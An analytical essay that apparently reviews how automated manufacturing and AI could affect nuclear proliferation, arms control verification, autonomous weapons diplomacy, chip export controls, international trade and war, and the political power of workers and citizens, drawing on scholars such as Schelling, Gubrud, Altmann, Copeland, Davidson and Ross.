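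If printers do help, the effect depends on how easily outsiders can tell a civilian programme from a military one. If the two looked exactly alike, every new reactor project would frighten neighbouring countries, which might start secret programmes of their own or attack early. If they were easy to tell apart, a country could build reactors without alarming anyone, and a government that wanted a bomb would stand out. Between these extremes, a government could hide a weapons programme among civilian ones, and governments with only civilian programmes would find it harder to prove that they weren't building weapons.

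In one example from the article, an inspector at a fuel company finds a file for printing a plutonium sphere, and the company says the file is for an experiment unrelated to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries from manufacturing nuclear weapons but doesn't list the activities that count as manufacturing, so the inspector may be unable to say whether anyone has broken the treaty.

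But printers also keep records, and manufacturers already fit many of them with sensors that send back data for business reasons. If suppliers and the International Atomic Energy Agency could see this data, they might learn more about a country's nuclear industry than inspections now reveal. The author doesn't predict which effect will be stronger, but wants governments and companies to build in this monitoring while the industry is young. The plan's weakness is that a government with something to hide can disconnect its printers, which would look suspicious only if nearly everyone else had left theirs connected.

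Montgomery doubts that printers will matter much either way, because a country needs experienced people, suitable industry and competent management as well as the technology itself. Between 1958 and 2002, governments gave other countries direct help with the most sensitive nuclear technologies at least fourteen times, and many of the recipients never built a weapon. Libya did little more than unpack the parts it had bought. If whole machines and expert advice often fail to produce a weapon, a stolen build file is unlikely to succeed more often.

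A secret plant could still be detected if it used printing. Printing produces less waste than cutting, which removes one clue, but a building full of printed centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) gives off as much heat as one full of ordinary centrifuges. Orders for certain metal powders could also be a warning. Montgomery acknowledges that such clues can be misleading. Aluminium tubes that North Korea had bought turned out to carry traces of highly enriched uranium, but the tubes Iraq ordered before the 2003 war were for rockets.

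Events since 2020 mostly support Montgomery. In March 2023 the American company Relativity Space launched a rocket that was about 85 percent printed by weight. It failed to reach orbit, and the company returned to conventional methods for much of its next design. In September 2024 the United States began requiring export licences for some advanced metal printers, a measure close to one Montgomery recommended. Both sides in Ukraine print drone parts, but the motors, batteries and chips that limit drone output come from ordinary factories.

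AI might lower one of Montgomery's main barriers, the need for practical skill. Forethought expects AI to coach factory workers through their phones, and the same coaching could help a weapons workshop, though there is no public evidence that it has. Montgomery thought autonomous weapons a greater threat to stability than printers, but expected cautious generals and poor computer vision to hold them back. That expectation now looks wrong, since drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv this month.

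### Schelling's race to rebuild

Arms control has worked best when inspectors could measure some physical sign of the forbidden object. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. A printer or robot that might make weapons next month has no such sign, because it is the same machine whatever its owner intends. No country will give up its car and electronics factories, either. A treaty could more easily limit finished weapons, but this would leave the capacity to make them in place.

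Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, thought this could be dangerous. After four senior American statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, called for the abolition of nuclear weapons in 2007 and 2008, Schelling replied in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that countries would still know how to make them. He predicted, in a passage that First Things (2009) reprinted, that a dozen or more governments would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans to rebuild nuclear weapons" and lists of one another's nuclear facilities to attack. Whoever got the first few bombs could threaten everyone else, so any crisis might set off a race to rebuild. Michael O'Hanlon (Brookings, 2012) accepts abolition as a goal but says that a treaty would need clear rules for rearming after someone broke it.

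The writer Jonathan Schell took a more hopeful view in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that if every country could rebuild quickly, none would gain much by cheating, and the ability to rebuild would itself be a deterrent.

For weapons from automated factories, a little arithmetic shows when each of them would be right. Suppose two countries each keep S weapons under a treaty, and each could convert civilian factories to make P weapons a day. One begins secretly, and the other notices and starts its own production d days later. At that moment the cheater's advantage is

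(S + Pd) ÷ S = 1 + Pd/S

The table takes P as 10,000 a day, which is less than half of Ukraine's present drone output.

| Weapons each side keeps under the treaty | Cheater's advantage, 10 days' delay | Cheater's advantage, 30 days' delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11 to 1 | 31 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 2 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 million | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |

The top row matches what Schelling feared, and the bottom row matches what Schell hoped for. A short delay matters more when the cuts are deeper. Once both sides are producing at the same rate, the ratio shrinks again, so a cheater would have to act quickly to exploit its lead.

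Growth in production capacity weakens such a treaty every year. If capacity doubles annually while the limit stays at 100,000 weapons, a ten-day delay in detecting cheating that allows an advantage of 2 to 1 this year would allow 3 to 1 next year and 5 to 1 the year after. To keep the ratio at 2 to 1, the two countries would have to double the number of permitted weapons or halve the detection time each year. Negotiators have seldom had to deal with this, because the capacity to make missiles and warheads never grew so fast for long.

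Schelling's argument applies less strongly to drones than to nuclear weapons in one respect, because threatening a whole country takes far more drones. A cheater therefore has to keep producing them, and hiding the work, for much longer. But a rival has a reason to bomb large factories before they finish converting. Spreading production among hundreds of workshops, as Ukraine has done, weakens that incentive. It also gives inspectors hundreds of places to visit, so governments may have to choose between capacity that can survive an attack and capacity that others can check.

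### Monitoring mass production

Gubrud thought the most threatening feature of a build-up would be the sheer mass of weapons, and that other countries could check a promise not to produce that mass. *Nanotechnology and International Security* proposes voluntary transparency, in which countries promise not to mass-produce weapons or prepare facilities to do so, and let their treaty partners run agreed monitoring equipment on their territory.

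In ordinary industry, inspectors could watch weapons depots, count what leaves the larger factories, and compare that output with deliveries of steel and electricity. They might learn most at explosives plants, because a delivery drone becomes a bomb only when someone adds a warhead, and few civilian businesses other than mines and quarries use explosives.

The simplest way for a state to break out of an agreement would be to expel the monitors and convert its factories openly, though it could also hide some production. Gubrud expected that even a threat of force might make governments leave a weak agreement. Expelling the monitors would at least warn the state's rivals. If assemblers could finish a build-up in a day, the warning would probably come too late, but if the state needed months to convert its industry, its rivals would have time to respond. Gubrud's remedy therefore suits a world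 without assemblers better than the one it was meant for. However, the promise not to prepare facilities is harder to apply in a world without assemblers, because the facilities are the factories of the civilian economy.

Gubrud also saw a political obstacle. Governments could most easily agree on monitoring in peacetime, but arms control's only natural supporter is a public that fears war, and that fear is lowest in peacetime.

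### Banning weapons before anyone deploys them

The German physicist Jürgen Altmann wants to act earlier. The hydrogen bomb and the missile with several warheads made the Cold War more dangerous, and countries were very slow to give them up once they had deployed them. In *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (2005), he therefore recommends that researchers study a new technology in advance, work out how armed forces would use it, and judge it by its effects on international law, military stability and people. Where the dangers are serious, researchers should propose limits and ways to verify compliance.

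Altmann used this method to develop a proposed ban on reusable, armed, uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. The ban covers remotely controlled vehicles as well as autonomous ones, because an owner could secretly convert one kind into the other by changing the software. Inspectors would look for weapons or places to mount them from a few metres away, and would visit test sites and development projects, but wouldn't have to examine software. Altmann also proposed a separate ban, with a few exceptions, on mobile machines smaller than a limit between 20 and 50 centimetres.

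A state could break out with robots built for other work. Altmann pointed out that many robots are modular, so someone could replace a gripper with a gun. Altmann therefore proposed limiting the number of unarmed military robots too, following the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which regulated some unarmed vehicles that closely resembled armed ones. But Altmann thought it unrealistic to keep armies from using the kinds of service robot that civilians would soon own in large numbers. A limit on the army's own robots won't much restrict a country that has tens of millions of factory and household robots.

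In 2005 a ban would have demanded very little of armies. Altmann notes that the United States would have had to stop mounting missiles on its Predator drones, while most other countries had nothing to give up. Both sides in Ukraine now use millions of small drones a year. Most of these destroy themselves on their targets, so a ban on reusable systems would not have covered them, though the size limit, if set near 50 centimetres, would have covered many. Their spread supports Altmann's argument for early action, but it also means that this opportunity has passed. The conventional forces treaty that Altmann hoped to build on also collapsed after Russia withdrew from it in 2023.

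### Checking AI chips

A newer proposal would monitor the computers that control automated production. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", describe AI chips in sealed cases, each with an added processor that can prove certain facts about the chip's work. A company could show, for instance, that it had trained a model within an agreed size limit without revealing the model or the data. In a stricter version, the processor would also block computations that broke the rules. Two rival blocs that distrusted each other's engineers could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave different results.

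Inspectors would visit data centres at random to confirm that registered chips were still there and that no one had opened the cases. They would also check that chip factories weren't making unregistered chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking about one finished device in a thousand for detailed testing. If someone has tampered with n devices, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

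1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to 10 percent for 100 devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and 95 percent for 3,000. Sampling therefore usually exposes large frauds but misses most small ones. A small fraud may be enough for some purposes. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model.

A state that wanted to break out could fill a secret data centre with older chips, secretly divert some of its registered chips, or stop providing proofs. The stricter version helps because a smuggled chip would still block forbidden work. It wouldn't stop a country with its own chip factories from making new chips without the added processor, although building up a large stock would take time.

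These checks would be better at detecting an industrial explosion than a weapons plant. If one server does the work of a hundred people, as Binder roughly assumes, an economy with the labour of 100 million people would need a million servers, which inspectors could hardly overlook. A weapons plant with the labour of 10,000 people would need only a hundred, which would fit in one large room. Chips inside the weapons would not solve the problem either. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a chip could detect whether it was flying a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping parcels or bombs.

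Aarne and Petrie also suggest that countries could promise to keep their armed forces near their present size, which would rule out a massive build-up of drones. Other governments could check this fairly well without special hardware. The promise resembles Gubrud's proposal and has the same gap, because a limit on existing drones does not restrict how fast a country could make more. Aarne and Petrie add that such a promise may reassure no one if one country's technology gets far ahead.

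None of these systems is in operation, and governments are moving away from inspection. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have concentrated on who decides to fire a weapon. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus among its 128 members, and Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that they couldn't agree to negotiate a binding ban.

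Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". On 21 November the members decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its contents or whether it would be binding. The Science Diplomat reported that experts have two years to draft it. Headlines differed on whether this was progress. The New Indian Express published *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) a day before Jurist published *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both headlines are accurate, but a text that needs the consent of Russia and the United States is unlikely to be strict.

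The United States and China have been even vaguer. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

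Neither the Geneva decision nor these statements would limit production. A country could keep a person in charge of every attack and still build ten million drones and factories able to make ten million more.

A strict rule on human control could, however, limit how many of those drones a country could use at once. If every drone needs its own pilot, an army can fly only as many drones as it has trained pilots, which restores some of the dependence on people that Gubrud expected automation to remove. If one officer may approve attacks by a hundred drones, the limit is a hundred times higher. Altmann's point about software also applies here. Inspectors couldn't be sure that the drones would always wait for approval, because a government could follow the rule in peacetime and remove the approval requirement with a software update when a war began.

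## Trade between states that can make everything at home

Fear of losing trade can restrain a government even when no treaty does. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler asked what would happen to the international order once assemblers and automated engineering removed the need for most international trade. Gubrud answered in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that countries would make goods for their own use from local materials, and trade in raw materials and finished products would gradually disappear. Poorer countries that had lived by selling labour or minerals would need the advanced countries' technology more than ever. The great powers might demand political loyalty in return for it, which would partly revive imperialism.

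Gubrud expected the worst quarrels to be over places that no one had been able to exploit before. Within a few years, molecular manufacturing would allow large-scale mining and building in the oceans, in Antarctica and in space. Some governments would want to share these places as a common heritage. Others would claim whatever they reached first and would have an obvious excuse to send armed forces there. Gubrud thought this issue was the most likely to divide even friendly democracies. It would arise just as declining trade removed one of their common interests in a stable world.

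Treder argued in 2005 that mutual assured destruction and countries' dependence on one another had prevented a third world war, and that molecular manufacturing threatened both. Countries that could supply themselves would have less reason to stay on good terms. Treder also worried about the transition. China then relied on more than $40 billion a year in foreign investment and might face violent unrest if foreigners stopped buying its goods.

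Drexler later came to nearly the opposite view. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, he argues that abundance would reduce the pressure to compete for markets and resources, because no country has a vital interest in a resource that is no longer scarce. His argument assumes that most countries get the technology. Drexler and Treder agree that trade would matter much less, but disagree about whether depending on other countries makes governments more careful or gives them something to fight over.

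### What local production would have to cost

Whether trade would fade at all depends on costs. Hanson's *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* describes a series of possible futures, each adding an assumption to the one before.

| Scenario | What has to be true | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | New products, such as smaller sensors |
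| General plants | Plants that make many kinds of product are cheaper to use than specialised ones | Production moves nearer to customers where transport is costly |
| Local production | Small general plants in or near homes run with almost no human help | Little need to ship finished goods |
| Over-capacity | Plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | Design becomes the main cost, as with software |
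| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | The first owner may gain a sudden commercial or military advantage |

Most trade in goods could end under the third scenario alone, without factories that copy themselves. But that scenario is still hard to achieve. A general plant usually uses more time, energy and material than a specialised one. It is the better choice only if mass production makes the plant itself cheap and switching it to a new product costs very little. General-purpose computers displaced most specialised signal processors in this way. A plant in someone's garage would also have to find and repair its own faults.

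Cheap shipping makes it even harder for local plants to compete. Suppose a factory in Vietnam makes a pair of shoes for $20 and ships them to Europe for $1. A European plant that makes them for $25 can't match that price. A 25 percent tariff on the factory price would raise the cost of the imported shoes to $26, making the local pair cheaper. Governments that feared an embargo could therefore use tariffs to make their countries self-sufficient well before local production was the cheapest choice.

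Countries that can make everything at home can still gain from trade. Suppose country A needs one factory-hour to make a tonne of steel and two to make a robot, while country B needs three hours for either. A is better at both, but it gives up two tonnes of steel for each robot it makes, while B gives up only one. If A buys B's robots for a tonne and a half of steel each, both gain. If B then builds factories as good as A's, both give up two tonnes per robot, and neither gains from this trade. So automation could reduce trade by making countries more alike, though they would still differ in ore, sunlight and land.

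Even with a plant in every town, people would still pay for energy, materials and designs, some of which would come from abroad. Hanson expects any company that owns the technical standards for such plants to hold a commanding position, like Intel and Microsoft in personal computers. A country could then make all its own goods and still depend on a foreign company for the design files.

### Whether trade keeps the peace

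Treder's argument belongs to the liberal tradition in international relations, which holds that trading partners avoid war because they would lose the benefits of trade. Realists argue that dependence makes a country vulnerable and gives it a motive to seize what it needs. On the realist view, self-sufficiency should make countries safer, much as Drexler hoped.

The political scientist Dale Copeland tried to combine the two in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015). *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* (Snyder 2015) summarises his argument that interdependence can lead to peace or war, depending on whether governments expect future trade to help them or leave them vulnerable.

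A made-up example shows why the present volume of trade can mislead. Suppose a country gains 10 a year from trade while it lasts, but would lose 5 a year if its partner cut it off, because its industries have come to rely on imports. If it puts the chance that trade will continue at p, it expects

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

If the state expects a war to leave it 2 a year worse off, it prefers peace as long as p is above 20 percent. At 90 percent, trade is worth 8.5 a year. At 10 percent, trade is worth −3.5, so war looks better at −2. The amount of trade today is the same in both cases.

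Copeland studied 40 crises and wars among great powers between 1790 and 1991 and found economic interdependence important in 30 of them, according to *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017). Copeland himself judged that the theory of trade expectations fitted almost all of the 30, realist theory about a third, and liberal theory only a tenth.

Liberal theory scores low partly because of the method. If trade prevents wars, the evidence is the wars that never happened, which a list of crises leaves out. In a set of reviews by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), Benjamin Fordham gives the example of Britain and the United States, which had little conflict after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895 and 1896. Fordham also doubts that one scholar could study the archives properly for so many cases, and notes that the book covers some in a few sentences. Fordham's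 most interesting objection is that Copeland's theory is an improved liberal one, because what a country stands to lose by fighting has always included its future trade, and scholars have used present trade mostly as a stand-in.

Statistical studies can include the peaceful years, but they disagree, partly because they measure dependence differently. Take two countries that each produce $1,000 billion a year and trade $20 billion with the world, half of it with each other. John Oneal and Bruce Russett, who compare trade with national income, would put their dependence at 1 percent, while Katherine Barbieri, who uses shares of total trade, would put it at 50 percent. Oneal and Russett found that more dependent countries tended to have less conflict with each other. Barbieri found no such benefit, and in some versions of her analysis she found more conflict. Other studies have found that the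 effect depends on whether the partners are democratic, rich, or good at enforcing contracts, all of which might make people more confident that trade will last.

Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig explain some of the confusion about whether trade prevents war. They found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade a lot with each other, but more likely to fight if they trade a lot with everyone else, because each can then replace the other as a trading partner. Morelli and Sonno combine the two effects in one ratio, the two countries' imports from each other divided by their total imports. In their data, pairs of countries with a higher ratio have fewer military disputes, especially if they are close together.

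This bears on Treder's argument because, by this measure, a general decline in trade doesn't make a war between two countries more likely, but the risk rises if they stop buying from each other and keep buying from everyone else. If two countries import 100 each, including 40 from each other, the measure is 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4. If local production halves every flow of goods, it becomes 40 ÷ 100, which is still 0.4. However, the measure can't be applied to a world with no trade at all, and there are no modern examples of one.

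If Copeland is right, the most dangerous time would be the transition to self-sufficiency, especially if some countries got there before others. A country that still needed imports would have good reason to doubt that a supplier becoming self-sufficient would go on selling on the same terms. Monteiro and Debs (2018) reach a similar conclusion about access to resources in *An Economic Theory of War*. They argue that when a strong state can limit what a weaker one invests in, the weaker state may prefer war even if its power is growing, and they use the Second World War as their example.

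### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also come to dominate the world without threatening anyone, by growing until every other economy was negligible. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether the leader in AI could do this.

Under ordinary growth it could not. As with any two rivals that double at the same rate, American output that is eight times Britain's today would still be eight times Britain's in a century. The result is different if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Davidson expects this once AI and robots do the work, since a country can then turn output into more labour, which produces more output. A simple formula for such growth is

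Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The table takes two countries that start at 2 and 1 and don't trade, with k at 0.1 a year.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 4 | 1.3 | 75% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.7 | 86% |
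| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 | 92% |
| 4.9 | 100 | 2.0 | 98% |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite after five years, so it must stop applying before then. The smaller country reaches a size of 2 after exactly five years and then repeats the larger one's path, so being twice as big is equivalent to a five-year head start. If neither country can ever double faster than once a year, the head-start formula 2^(L/T) gives a final ratio of 2⁵, or 32 to 1, and the larger country ends up with 97 percent of the combined total. If the limit is one doubling every two years, the larger country ends up with 85 percent. A country could therefore become dominant at the speeds that Binder and Forethought estimate for ordinary industry, if the rest of the argument holds.

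One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade. The growth of a small country that trades freely depends on its whole trading bloc, so the competition is between blocs rather than countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the other countries together could outgrow it unless its share rose above half. Davidson thinks AI might raise it that far, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70 percent. The comparison is weak, since Britain started so small that it ended with only about a tenth of world output. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they could try to outgrow the rest of the world without such a gain.

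The next objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Chip production alone involves essential steps in many countries, and if the United States lost access to the Dutch company ASML, it would have to rediscover how to make ASML's machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. If output doubled every year, a country would recover in about 19 months, and a patient government might accept the loss or threaten to end trade to get better terms. But this assumes that every country loses the same share of its output. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it and the others lost only one-third of theirs, the leader would fall behind, with 20 percent of the original world output to the others' 27 percent or so. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely, and it would also be less risky for the leader.

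Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can adopt technology that the leader had to discover, which is how Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a single graph of how it improved with more computing made similar systems easier to build. Companies can train their own models on the answers of better ones, and engineers can reverse-engineer a robot or a chip. The leading country's businesses would also compete to sell their technology. Davidson imagines American AI instructing German workers to build robots in German factories, where those robots would then build the next generation. The US government could forbid the sale, but American companies would lose revenue and perhaps the customer, who could turn to China.

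The last objection is that leaving partners behind would set a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25, so everyone has some reason not to start. This would restrain an alliance more than a single country, whose government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. The restraint might also be weaker in an alliance with a shared ideology, whose members might trust each other not to split.

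Davidson tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest only if it made a large and well-organised effort to stop copying. The most likely such effort is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls to shut out authoritarian countries. The lead might still be temporary, because the followers would catch up once the leader ran out of useful discoveries. Space could make the lead permanent, because less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that accounted for 90 percent of the world economy when it took possession of the solar system could keep that share indefinitely. The quarrel over unclaimed territory that Gubrud describes would then be about who stays rich, and a country with little to lose in trade might well refuse to give way.

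Davidson also asks whether a company could do it. A company that somehow acquired $1 trillion of machinery and had nine months before rivals matched its AI would need to double its machinery every month to pass the $400 trillion or so that the rest of the world owns. At Forethought's estimate of one doubling a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take more than eight years.

### Chips, memory and the controls of 2026

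So far AI has made countries depend more on a few foreign suppliers. ASML still has no competitor for its best machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the memory. Unlike Hanson's general-purpose factory, these companies' plants are specialised, very expensive and slow to build.

The memory shortage of 2026 shows how little customers can do quickly when supply runs short. AI data centres have bought so much memory that phone and computer makers have had to pay more for the rest, and few countries could respond by making their own.

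Concentrated supply also lets governments put pressure on rivals by restricting exports. The United States bars the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, though its policy has not moved steadily in one direction. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider sales of some chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), issued guidance telling exporters to keep seeking licences for advanced chips meant for Chinese-owned companies outside China.

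A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers there. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, adds that data centres serving these customers must identify who is using the chips, and that members of Congress want stricter laws.

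Early reports suggest that the controls are hurting Chinese AI companies. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), unnamed sources say that Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing abroad. Another company, Z.AI, may delay the release of a model of about three trillion parameters from November until 2027. One source attributed this partly to better safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes even worse prospects for the Chinese laboratories.

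The rule was only a week old when The Business Times published these accounts, so most of the damage they describe is a forecast, and companies under pressure may have reasons to exaggerate it. The delay from distillation safeguards is more interesting because it had already happened. Davidson thought blocking this kind of copying might be extremely hard, but private companies seem to have slowed it without a government plan. However, Z.AI also released a smaller model that month, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. A follower that can't copy may develop its own methods, and a six-month delay falls far short of giving the leader permanent dominance.

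The controls also create the conditions that worried Copeland. China still needs American chips, expects to have trouble getting them, and can see that Congress wants to go further. A Chinese government that believed AI would decide the balance of power might consider drastic measures, and Taiwan's chip plants make the island more valuable to both sides. For now, the danger is limited because the United States and China depend on each other. China showed this in 2025 by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which are used in the magnets of electric motors, and the two governments then agreed on a truce. If automated factories let the United States do without Chinese metals and parts before China could do without American chips, that restraint would weaken.

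### Whether robots bring factories home

The best-known attempt to use automation to bring manufacturing back to rich countries failed. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States in the late 2010s, but closed both in 2020 and moved some of the technology to its suppliers in Asia. If automation were about to end trade in manufactured goods, we would expect rich countries to be regaining the work they once sent abroad.

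Studies of ordinary industrial robots give mixed results. The economist Marius Faber compared Mexican towns between 1990 and 2015 and found that those competing most directly with American robots lost jobs, particularly among machine operators with little schooling. But the World Bank economists Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers found that when industries in rich countries installed more robots, they bought more from poorer countries and sold more to them. Robots lowered costs, so companies produced more and needed more foreign parts. The two findings are compatible because robots can replace the work done in one Mexican town, while the factories that use them may buy more parts from another.

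Robots have mostly been installed where there are already factories. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, 54 percent of them in China. This fits Davidson's expectation that automation would spread through existing industry around the world. It is bad news for countries that hoped to take over China's cheap manufacturing as Chinese wages rose, because a Chinese factory that replaces its workers with machines has less reason to move to a country like Ethiopia.

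These studies cover machines that each do a few fixed tasks, so they are weak evidence about robots that could do any factory job. If factories used such robots, wages would no longer affect where they were located, and an exporter whose main advantage was cheap labour could lose its market to any country with cheap energy and good ports. Clothing has had some protection because limp cloth is hard for machines to handle, but Binder's laundry-folding robots suggest that this won't last. Clothes bring in more than four-fifths of Bangladesh's income from exported goods.

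## Workers, wages and the power of the state

If robots in Europe took over the sewing, Bangladesh's garment workers would lose their jobs and few Europeans would gain any. Most people in the countries that own the robots could also lose the income and bargaining power that came from work, even as production grew.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler distinguished between states that serve their people and states that use them. Both kinds have needed workers, because their power has depended on human labour. Drexler thought advanced technology would end that need. A state that served its people could then make them rich, but a totalitarian state might get rid of people it no longer needed.

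Gubrud extended the argument in *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Wage labour would disappear, leaving city dwellers without work, land or much hope of improving their position. Democracies would have to decide through mass politics how former workers would live, and frightened voters might turn to demagogues. Dictators or very rich industrialists might deport, kill or closely control "surplus" populations. Turmoil at home could bring rash leaders to power, making conflicts abroad more likely. Gubrud expected AI to cause even more upheaval than molecular manufacturing, so this part of the forecast does not depend on assemblers.

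More recent writers focus less on demagogues than on governments that can ignore the public. Binder argues that governments have been accountable partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with oil revenue can already neglect their people, and full automation "could make every state a petrostate". *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to the whole of society. It argues that even if no AI system rebelled, companies and governments would replace people one job at a time because machines do the work better, and institutions would gradually stop serving people they no longer need.

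### From wages to political influence

Wages might rise at first. Binder expects an investment boom to draw more people into factories, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before machines can do everything. As long as some tasks need people, cheap machines make those tasks more valuable.

Once a robot can do a job as well as a person, its cost limits what the person can earn. Binder's $30,000 robot, working around the clock, pays for itself in six weeks if it replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If it lasts five years, the purchase price comes to about 70 cents an hour. Even if computing, power and repairs tripled that cost, a person doing the same work could earn only about $2 an hour. Manufactured goods would be much cheaper by then, but land might not be.

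Workers can also lose influence while their pay is rising. Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 60. Output then quadruples, and the workers' share falls to 20 percent. They now receive 80, a third more than before, but the owners' income has risen from 40 to 320. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They also describe an absolute form, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

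Lower wages would affect tax revenue. A government that relies on taxes from wages has reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, but one that relies on taxes from AI profits has more reason to please the companies that earn them.

Soldiers and police have a different kind of influence, because they can refuse orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Obedient machines would remove that check, and automated surveillance could help a government stop protests before they spread. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states extended rights partly because they needed willing soldiers and taxpayers. Even if that is how people won their rights, they would not necessarily lose them once the need had gone. Costa Rica abolished its army in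 1948 and the United States ended conscription in 1973, and both have continued to hold competitive elections.

Strikes would lose most of their force if machines could replace the strikers, but votes might keep theirs. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet governments spend a great deal on them because they vote and because younger voters expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft and interpret laws that few people understood. This is possible, but citizens would lose power more slowly and less certainly than the comparison with oil states suggests.

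*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make dictatorships less secure, because secret police can't frighten an AI system into obeying and automation would leave more citizens unemployed and angry. This argument depends on the machines being unreliable, since public anger matters much less to a dictatorship whose machines obey it.

### What oil states show

There is a large literature on the comparison with oil. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. From 1960 to 1979, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to do so as countries with it. Ross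 attributes this to most oil-rich developing countries nationalising their oil industries in the 1970s, which gave rulers money that had previously gone to foreign companies.

Rulers with such money can keep taxes low and buy support. Ross describes a field experiment with 1,863 Indonesian villagers in which a "taxation" treatment led people to monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. Comparisons between countries also support the tax explanation, but less firmly.

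*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their scores on a democracy index had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend, and by about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell and protests increased, as the theory predicts. Automated factories have no such peak, so a government funded by their profits might never face this pressure.

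Some scholars doubt that the resource curse exists. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past rather than with other countries and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and damage to democracy. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reply that this may hold for the years before the 1970s but not since about 1980. *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, which combines many studies, finds an overall negative link between oil and democracy that varies a good deal by region and with a country's institutions.

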